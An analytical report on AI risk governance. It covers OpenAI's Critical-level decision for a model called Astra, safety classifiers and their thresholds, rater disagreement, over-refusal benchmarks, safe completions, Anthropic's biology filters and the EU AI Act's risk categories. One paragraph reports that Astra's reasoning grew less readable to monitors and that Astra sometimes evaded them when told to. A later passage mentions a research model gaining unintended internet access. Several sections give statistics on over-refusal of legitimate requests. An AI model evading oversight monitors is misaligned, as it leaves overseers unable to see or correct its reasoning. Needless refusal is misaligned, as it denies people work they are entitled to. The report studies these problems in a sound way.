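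OpenAI answers that the framework never banned releasing Critical models. The Safety Advisory Group has to judge the risk that remains after safeguards, and can recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leadership accepted that they were. The company had been strengthening the safeguards since at least 7 August, so it did not do all the work in two days. At launch it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later.

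That is a fair reading of the rules, and the short interval is a weak objection. A stronger objection concerns the instruction to halt development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. The 2025 framework lists security practices and example safeguards for High models but none for Critical ones. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet on 18 August it was still planning the update, and two weeks later it applied the old definition to Astra. It described Astra's safeguards in detail, but outsiders could not compare them with a standard written beforehand.

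They therefore have to judge for themselves whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Four private testing firms found no way around the safeguards serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with attacks, and the company added further protections. It also reported that Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read for signs of trouble, had become less dependable. When OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, Astra complied in 60.9% of passages of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to evade the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

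The restrictions can also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Such false positives could delay defenders in fixing a flaw that an attacker might find with another model.

### Rewriting the framework

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as at release. Most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 17 August, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July. OpenAI disputed the report and said the team still existed.

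OpenAI published a second rulebook, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The framework notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model's classification under one does not determine its classification under the other.

OpenAI was still working on new rules in late September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described its ideal form of these documents, safety cases, as an aspiration. Safety cases are evidence-based arguments like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. Such a document could cover a model's behaviour, access and safeguards, which a capability level leaves out. But like Anthropic's risk reports,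 it would be harder for outsiders to check than a fixed threshold.

By then OpenAI had stopped work again, pausing training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also described a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

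## Labelling requests and answers as safe or unsafe

OpenAI and Anthropic rate a model's dangers before they release it. After release, developers also need a way to decide whether the model should answer each request, often millions of times a day. They leave most of these decisions to safety classifiers, which are AI models, usually small, that label a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Anthropic introduced filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4.

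### From ratings to a cut-point

Bielik Guard, a free classifier for Polish text, is a typical example. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm, and each text received seven or eight ratings (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026, *Bielik Guard*). The researchers then trained a model to predict the share of volunteers who would put a text in each category. The model gives each new text a score between 0 and 1 for each of the five categories, and by default it flags any category that scores above 0.5.

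Users can change the 0.5 threshold, and small changes to it matter. The first version of Bielik Guard flagged too many texts as crime, so the researchers recalibrated the threshold for that category. This mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. In the smaller of their two models, false positives on real user requests fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, the share flagged fell from 70% to 56%.

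Some developers write rules first and have an AI model generate the training examples. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier trained this way, with 2,940 subcategories of content. For every harmful subcategory, its developers created harmless requests with the same topic and similar vocabulary, so that the classifier would learn to recognise intent, not just alarming words. The smaller version flags an average of 4.3% of harmless prompts and misses an average of 9.5% of harmful ones across seven tests. The developers examined the misses and concluded that the test's label was wrong in most cases.

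Tests also differ in what is labelled unsafe. Alibaba's Qwen team built a classifier with a third label, "controversial", which users can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives results for both modes as F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on the Aegis test, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation test. No single threshold suits both tests, because the people who labelled them used different thresholds for "unsafe".

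The Qwen team trained strict and loose versions of the classifier by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples, then gave an example the third label, controversial, if the versions disagreed about it. How wide the controversial category is therefore depends on the proportions the team chose.

### How much raters disagree

Most datasets have only three to five ratings per item, too few to show how divided people are. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans of varied age, sex and ethnicity, who each rated the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe reply. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. They dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation, and counted a rating as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any question.

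Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. The raters disagreed a great deal about individual conversations, which these totals don't show. Their majority label also differed from that of the company's safety experts in 34% of conversations. In 30%, the expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, and in 4% it was the other way round. A classifier trained on the experts' labels would therefore be much stricter than one trained on the majority's.

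Agreement also varied between ethnic groups, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters scored highest on a standard measure of reliability, while white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. People would probably agree more about ordinary requests, since these conversations came from deliberate provocation. Raters also disagree about AI-generated images. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports a reliability of only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, for nearly 32,000 ratings.

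A majority vote among a few raters depends partly on chance. Suppose 40% of the public would call a reply unsafe. A random panel of three would label it unsafe 35% of the time, and a panel of five would do so 32% of the time. A panel of 104 would almost always label it safe, but that label would hide the 40% who disagree.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates three causes of disagreement between raters over safety labels. Some raters misunderstand the task, and better training can help them. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, and the developer should reword it. For example, a ban on offensive language might not say whether someone may quote such language for teaching. In other cases, raters have different values, and the developer has to decide whose views count. A majority vote treats all three as the same problem.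 Ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, because rewording a policy often means choosing between values.

Experts also disagree about these labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that specialists rating chatbots' answers on mental health disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer can do the most damage. Training a classifier on their labels would mean treating contested opinions as facts.

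One remedy is to train on the spread of ratings, as Bielik Guard's developers did. Their model learns that a text flagged by 66% of volunteers differs from one flagged by all of them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where the uncertainty is genuine, a model should learn the spread as the truth. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tested the approach on 3,113 pairs of sentences, with 100 people judging whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first. Training on the full spread instead of the majority label brought an improvement that a developer would miss by checking only accuracy. Accuracy barely changed (78% against 77%), but the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

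Kohli estimates that a model needs 20 to 50 ratings per item to learn which items divide people. Some of the disagreement between raters is error, so careless raters still have to be removed even when each item has many ratings.

### The cost of each mistake

A share of raters is not a probability of harm. If 30% of people call an answer unsafe, that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance that someone will get hurt. To choose a cut-point sensibly, a developer needs an estimate of the probability of harm, p, and of two costs. C_fp is the cost of a false positive, such as a student who doesn't get help with homework. C_fn is the cost of a false negative, such as a criminal who does get help with a crime. If correct decisions cost nothing, then

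expected cost of blocking = (1 − p) × C_fp

expected cost of allowing = p × C_fn

Blocking is better when it has the lower expected cost, which happens when

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

| Cost of a missed harm, compared with a wrongful block | Block when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |
| 9,999 times as high | 0.01% |

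A 50% cut-point for the probability of harm is right only if missing a harm and wrongly blocking a request are equally bad. If missing a harm is 99 times as bad, the developer should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless. A block then means only that the risk was too high to accept, not that the request was probably harmful.

The rule gives a definite answer only if the developer can estimate how bad each kind of error is. This is feasible for vulgar language, and a wrong estimate there does little damage. For biological weapons, nobody knows the damage from a missed harm to within a factor of ten, and changing the estimate by that much moves the cut-point by nearly as much. The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which are hard to get for events that have rarely or never happened.

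### When harmful requests are rare

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless (999,900) | 5,000 | 994,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 blocked requests are harmful, or about 2%. The classifier is accurate on both kinds of request, but there are so many harmless ones that even a small error rate blocks thousands of them. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

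In a published test on real user requests, 78% of the requests that Bielik Guard flagged were harmful, and it wrongly flagged 0.63% of the harmless ones. Together, these figures imply that at least 2% of the requests in the test were harmful. If only 1 in 10,000 had been harmful, less than 2% of its flags would have been correct at the same false positive rate, even if it had caught every harmful request.

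A filter can be worth having even if 98% of its blocks are wrong. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, then 95 correct blocks prevent 9,405 units of harm, while 5,000 wrongful ones cause 5,000. The filter does more good than harm as long as a missed harm is more than about 53 times as bad as a wrongful block. These figures are averages over all blocked requests, though, and those just above the cut-point may be much less likely to be harmful than the rest, so a higher cut-point could be better still.

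The 2% figure is a strong reason not to treat a block as proof of wrongdoing, because a company that banned every user whose request it blocked would mostly ban innocent people. A block makes more sense as a reason for a closer look, at least when the topic is serious enough to justify the effort.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Language models also refuse requests without a separate filter, and they make similar mistakes. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to stop a program, but a model that reacts to the word "kill" may refuse. XSTest, an early test of this problem, used 250 harmless prompts in ten categories to show that models refused some questions only because they resembled dangerous ones. OR-Bench, a later test with 80,000 prompts, found that among 32 models, the safer ones also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

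Refusals are now uncommon in everyday use. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three models with public weights refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 real chatbot prompts. Some of those refusals were probably correct, since the collection may still contain harmful prompts.

Models differ widely in how often they refuse biology research requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three such requests. The requests in a set describe the same kind of task, such as designing a protein that binds to a target, but the target might be a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium or a bacterial toxin. In May 2026, the researchers gave these requests to 19 models. The most permissive model refused 0.1% of the time and the strictest 94.6%.

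A model that refuses everything will refuse every risky request, so a high refusal rate does not show that a model is good at telling risky requests from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used Youden's J, which is the share of risky requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, although it ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskier requests.

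Even J assumes that a model should refuse the risky group. It assigns requests to groups using official lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, which is consistent but crude, because a protein that binds to a toxin might be the start of an antidote. Nine of 18 leading models gave hedged, partial help with the riskiest group, which a count of refusals records as plain compliance.

### Partial answers and weaker models

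OpenAI has tried to make partial help a deliberate policy. It used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to want. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting firework material. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious, although the information was equally dangerous.

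Under the newer method, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a safe completion (general guidance without the dangerous details) and a refusal that suggests alternatives. During training, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A careful overview that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, the highest reward of the three, so the model learns to give answers like it.

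OpenAI used this method for GPT-5. GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on requests with both good and bad uses and by 10 points on malicious requests. In tests with 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe and 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

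GPT-5 is a stronger model in other ways too, so the method may not account for all of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in the method. Reviewers rated 90% of answers from the model trained with the new method safe, compared with 87% for the old method, and preferred the new model for helpfulness by 53% to 30%. These results are good evidence that the new method improves helpfulness but weaker evidence that it improves safety.

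Safe completions still require a line between safe and unsafe. OpenAI's policy now forbids answers that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", and "materially" has borderline cases just as "significantly" does. But the line now divides possible answers instead of possible questions, so the model can stay on the safe side of it and still be useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious variant, in which the model refuses the same requests but does so more constructively.

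Anthropic uses a different intermediate response for Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flags a biology request, the request goes to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests redirected in this way, knowing that most of these redirections would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

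The 85% figure shows that users are interrupted less often, but not whether the classifier misses more harm. In the example with a million requests, blocks could fall by 85%, from 5,095 to about 764, whether the classifier still caught all 95 harmful requests or none. Anthropic says it checked separately that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research.

The cost rule helps explain why a broad filter can make sense when a weaker model is available. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs 1 and a missed harm costs 99. Passing a harmless request to the weaker model costs only 0.2, because the user still gets a decent answer. Passing it a harmful request costs 9, because the weaker model gives some help. The expected costs are then

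- full answer: 99p
- weaker model: 0.2(1 − p) + 9p
- refusal: 1 − p

The best choice is to answer fully when p is below about 0.2%, use the weaker model when p is between 0.2% and 8%, and refuse when p is above 8%. Without the weaker model, the developer would refuse every request with p above 1%. Adding the weaker model sends fewer requests to the best model but also greatly reduces refusals.

### Research that could heal or harm

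In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which it could not tell from the requests what the research was for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the people involved were working scientists and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Research | Possible benefit | Possible danger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that help chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | The classifier blocked a grant application |
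| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic strain | A strain that spreads between people | Classifiers limited the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of smallpox evade immunity | Weakened viruses | Viruses that evade immunity better | Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application |
| Designing molecules based on venom | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | The work went largely unhindered |
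| Redesigning toxins | Medicines | New toxic agents | The work went largely unhindered |

The classifiers were built mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, the concern behind CB-1, so allowing the venom and toxin work was not a malfunction. But Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify intent in highly technical fields, and so cannot allow all the good uses while blocking the bad ones.

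More information about the scientists would settle some of these cases, but not all. An honest researcher might make bird flu more infectious to help prepare for a pandemic. That work would produce both useful knowledge and a dangerous virus, and people who knew every detail could still disagree about whether to call it harmful.

Anthropic still had to do something with each request. It could answer, refuse or use a weaker model, but leaving a request unanswered would in effect refuse it. This need to act is the best defence of a yes-or-no label on a graded property. Someone can think that there is no sharp boundary between safe and harmful biology and still think that a particular request should not be answered today. It would be a mistake, though, to infer from the refusal that the scientist was building a weapon. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude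 AI* referred to "possible biological weapons development", which is fair only if readers notice the word "possible".

Anthropic banned the venom and toxin accounts because the users were in regions where it does not offer its models. That rule is close to a bright line, and it let the company act without answering the harder question of what the research was for. But location is a poor proxy for danger. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The rule would also not cover an equally worrying project in a country where Claude is available.

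Anthropic would prefer to offer its strongest biology abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This should improve the estimate of p, since the same request is less worrying from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account. These checks would not always reveal the purpose of the work, because the scientists may not know it themselves. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

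## The risk categories of the EU AI Act

Anthropic's filters have to infer the purpose of a biology request. The European Union's AI Act also treats AI systems according to their purpose, but it uses the purpose the seller intends, which the seller must decide before putting the system on the market. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028.

### A pyramid drawn over several lists

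The EU AI Act has separate lists of banned practices, high-risk systems and transparency duties, and a system can be on two lists at once or on none. People usually simplify this into a pyramid. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, uses one with four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk.

Article 5 bans nine practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet for faces to build a recognition database, and reading people's emotions at work or in school. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent.

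Article 6 defines high-risk systems, which are legal but come with heavy duties. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

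Article 50 sets transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI system and marking AI-generated content. These duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) therefore leaves "limited risk" out of its account of the Act's levels, citing the argument that it is not a distinct level. Most other systems have no mandatory requirements, apart from a general duty on companies to support their staff's understanding of AI. General-purpose models have their own chapter, in which the strictest duties depend partly on the amount of compute used in training.

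Emotion recognition falls on different lists in the Act depending on its purpose. An employer may not use it to monitor how cheerful staff are. The employer may use the same software for medical or safety reasons, but it is then high-risk, and the employer must also tell people about it.

Even the bans involve matters of degree. One covers AI that exploits vulnerable people, but only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The new ban on sexual images also applies to image generators that were not built to make them. A company may not sell such a generator if it foreseeably and repeatably produces these images, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Two companies could therefore sell equally capable generators, one legally and one illegally, because their filters differ.

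### How a use becomes high-risk

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. "Significant" has the same borderline cases here as in Anthropic's weapons thresholds, but the law narrows it to four situations. The descriptions on the left follow the current legal text, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces, and the examples on the right are illustrative.

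| Exception | Possible example in hiring |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Converting CVs to a common format |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Polishing the wording of a recruiter's report |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing human judgment | Pointing out assessments that depart from earlier practice, for a person to review |
| A preparatory task | Translating applications before a recruiter reads them |

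A system on the Annex III list is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. Profiling roughly means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they would do a job.

The provider (the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name) decides whether an exception applies. Before selling the system or putting it into use, the provider has to write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The authorities can ask to see the written reasons.

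The Act does not require anyone to measure how much harm a system does in order to classify it. Hiring software remains high-risk even if a company proves that it makes fewer mistakes than human recruiters and treats applicants more fairly, because Annex III covers the use and has no exception for good performance.

The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list if it is at least as risky as those already there. It considers factors such as how many people the use could affect, how far they depend on the outcome, and how easily the harm could be reversed. But the new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas. A chatbot designed as a companion for lonely people is in none of them, unless it also does something listed, such as recognising emotions. If such chatbots harmed many of their users, the Commission could not use this power to make them high-risk, and EU legislators would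 have to change the law.

### One language model in three jobs

Suppose a software company builds three products on the same language model and sells them to a retailer. One drafts adverts, one answers customers' questions, and one ranks job applicants. The software company is the provider of all three, and the retailer is the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. Based on the summary in Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, the main duties would be roughly as follows:

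| Use | Category | Software company | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting adverts | Transparency duties | Mark the output as AI-generated | Disclose any deepfakes |
| Answering customers | Transparency duties | Make sure customers know they are dealing with AI, and mark the output | Little beyond training its staff |
| Ranking applicants | High-risk | Manage risks, control the quality of data, document the system, make human oversight possible and ensure accuracy | Follow the instructions, assign someone to oversee the system, use relevant data, monitor it and keep logs |

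A rejected applicant can also ask for an explanation of the decision. If the employer were a public university, it would have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The developer of the underlying language model must give the software company information about the model, but does not become responsible for the hiring product just because the company built it on that model.

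The software company probably could not rely on the argument that its ranking only prepares for a recruiter's decision, because ranking applicants means evaluating people from their personal data, which is profiling. In *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the law firm Cuatrecasas also reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on Article 6 do not treat a system that gives a specific recommendation as preparatory. Putting a person in charge of the final choice would not change the category, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. Dividing the product into harmless-looking modules would not help either, since Gowling WLG notes that the draft allows authorities to treat connected systems as one.

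The line between the first and third products is less clear when the advert is for a job. Annex III lists placing targeted job adverts, so software that chooses who sees an advert is high-risk. Software that only writes the advert is a borderline case. It has a role in recruitment but does not evaluate anyone, and the provider could reasonably argue that writing the text is a narrow or preparatory task.

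The duties can also move from one company to another. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Suppose the retailer doesn't buy the hiring product and instead has its customer-service chatbot rank applicants. The retailer would then be responsible for the documentation and risk management that it had expected a supplier to handle. A manager could easily cause this by pasting CVs into the chatbot, though it is unclear whether one manager's experiment would count as a new purpose for the system.

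### How well people apply the categories

The best-known attempt to apply the categories to real systems used drafts of the law that were still under negotiation. In March 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, assessed more than 100 business systems. Its *AI Act* (2023) put 18% in the high-risk category and 42% in the low-risk category, and could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) gives the number of systems as 106, so about 42 were unclear. Most of these concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

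The 40% figure, often cited to argue that the Act is too vague, is out of date because the study did not take account of the Article 6(3) exceptions. The appliedAI Institute also acknowledges that it had too little information about some of the systems. A few questions to the manufacturer might have settled those cases, so they were borderline only relative to the information the institute had.

The appliedAI Institute's later study, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, left far fewer cases unclassified. It used legal expertise, a language model and manual checks to classify the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German startups, and could not classify 69 of them (11%). Of the other 559, 48.3% were low-risk, 26.3% had transparency duties, 25.4% were high-risk and none was prohibited. The clearer final text of the Act probably explains part of the fall from 40% to 11%, but the two studies also covered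 different kinds of company and used different methods. The startup study put each company in only one group, although a high-risk system may also have transparency duties.

Those studies relied on specialists, whereas Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, examined how ordinary staff cope. They built an online questionnaire that leads users through the Act, and 78 employees of a large industrial company tried it, 11 under observation and 67 alone. Of the 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine mentioned the question about Annex I, where users have to know whether any of 20 EU product laws applies and whether it requires an outside check. In the smaller group, only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool alone.

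Users in the observed sessions also made mistakes that they did not notice. When the tool asked about banned practices, several people thought about how someone might misuse their system instead of what they had built it to do. Others struggled with the term "safety component", which the Act defined differently from EU machinery law. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could apply it confidently and get the wrong answer.

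This is good evidence that the classification is hard, but Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how often people agree. Their participants worked on different systems, and measuring agreement would require several people to classify the same system independently.

Language models do fairly well on the high-risk category. In the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which tests AI systems on generated scenarios, precision for "high-risk" was 0.82 and recall was 0.88. For every 100 high-risk scenarios, the system found 88 and wrongly labeled about 19 others as high-risk. It had more trouble telling "limited" from "minimal", and the paper notes that the choice could go either way depending on the keywords in a scenario. That is unsurprising if "limited risk" isn't a real level. Asking whether a system talks to people or generates content would work better than asking how limited its risk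 is.

### Late guidelines and later deadlines

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines explaining Article 6, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. It published its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote during the consultation that there was no formal timetable for adopting the draft, although the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

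Meanwhile the EU postponed the high-risk duties themselves. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains that the technical standards companies were meant to follow were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

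| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking of content by generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The software company in the example therefore already has to make sure customers know they are dealing with a chatbot, but the high-risk duties for its hiring product are still a year away. If it puts the product on the market before 2 December 2027, those duties will apply only once it makes significant changes to the design. An identical product launched a week after that date would have to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes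 them.

The amendment also revised the definition of "safety component", which lawmakers conceded was not clear enough for providers to apply and risked making too many systems high-risk. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance now fall outside the definition, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that adjusts a boiler to save gas would be exempt if a fault could at worst leave a room cold, but not if it could cause an explosion. Someone must still judge how likely an explosion has to be to meet the "would endanger" test.

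AI in factory machines, such as a system that keeps a metal press from crushing its operator, can still be labelled high-risk under the Act, but most of its requirements will come from machinery law. The Commission has to update that law by August 2028.

### Should the category follow the amount of risk?

Suppose two hiring systems each wrongly reject 2% of applicants. A village shop uses one to assess ten people a year and wrongly rejects one person every five years. A national job site uses the other to assess a million people a year and wrongly rejects 20,000 of them. The Act classes both systems as high-risk. Critics argue that this is disproportionate because the category depends on the field in which people use a system, not on how much harm it is likely to do.

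*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli et al., 2024) proposes to fix this by judging a system in concrete scenarios, using a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. An assessor considers the source of the danger, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what anyone can do in response, then weighs the risk against the competing values at stake. The shop and the job site would differ greatly in exposure, and a system used on people desperate for work would be rated riskier than one used on executives with several offers.

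The Act already allows some judgment of this kind. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and it requires high-risk providers to adapt their risk management to the system's purpose and actual dangers. Small companies can also file simpler documents. The shop's supplier and the job site's supplier therefore share a label but need not do the same amount of work. The objection also partly assumes that harms to different people add up. If software rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, she suffers the same wrong whether she is the only one or one of thousands, and some legal scholars doubt that fundamental rights can be quantified at all.

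The main reply to the critics is that a company has to know its duties while it is still designing a product, because it can't easily add logs or repair its training data afterwards. If the category depended on how many people a system affects, a hiring product could be low-risk at launch and become high-risk as it sold more, and a small supplier would need a full risk assessment just to find out whether the law required one. With a list, the supplier can look up "filter job applications" and plan accordingly.

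A calculated risk would also be open to dispute. Suppose that one system does minor harm to 1 person in 100, and another does grave harm to 1 in 100,000. If grave harm is 1,000 times as bad as minor harm, the two are equally risky, since 0.01 × 1 and 0.00001 × 1,000 both equal 0.01. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the second system is ten times riskier. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies looking at severity first, in which case the second system might rank higher whatever the multiplier. They also found that the EU had presented no method for the calculation in its original impact assessment or its later guidelines. They warn that providers who could choose their own method might engage in "risk hacking" by picking one that gave a low enough result.

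That worry also applies to Article 6(3), since the provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exception and saves a lot of money if it decides that the system is not high-risk. Documentation and registration make a bad-faith judgment easier to catch, though authorities would still have to look for it. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

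The practical reply is strongest where the list is clear, as it is for ranking applicants. It is weaker for a manufacturer that can't tell whether its software is a safety component, because that company faces a crude fixed category without the predictability that is supposed to justify it. Scenarios seem more useful for deciding how much a provider must do once its system is in a category, or for helping the Commission decide which uses belong on the list. Novelli and colleagues suggest using their method within the Act, both to judge whether a risk is significant and to build companies' internal risk management.

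## Training-compute thresholds in law

For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act sets a training-compute threshold instead of listing uses. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California has a similar threshold at 10²⁶, and New York will have one from January 2027. Lawyers call such a rule a bright line because it takes little judgment to apply. Models don't change abruptly at 10²⁵ operations, so these thresholds look like crude binning. Whether they are defensible depends largely on what the law requires of models above them.

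### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token of training text, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion.

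6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) = 3.8 × 10²⁵

The smaller model is below the EU's line and the larger one is nearly four times above it.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed actually used. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the continued training of existing models, used this method. One short stage ran on 16 chips for 10,674 seconds at 30% of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. All the stages for the larger Thomson model totaled 4.6 × 10²³ operations, far below the 10²⁵ threshold.

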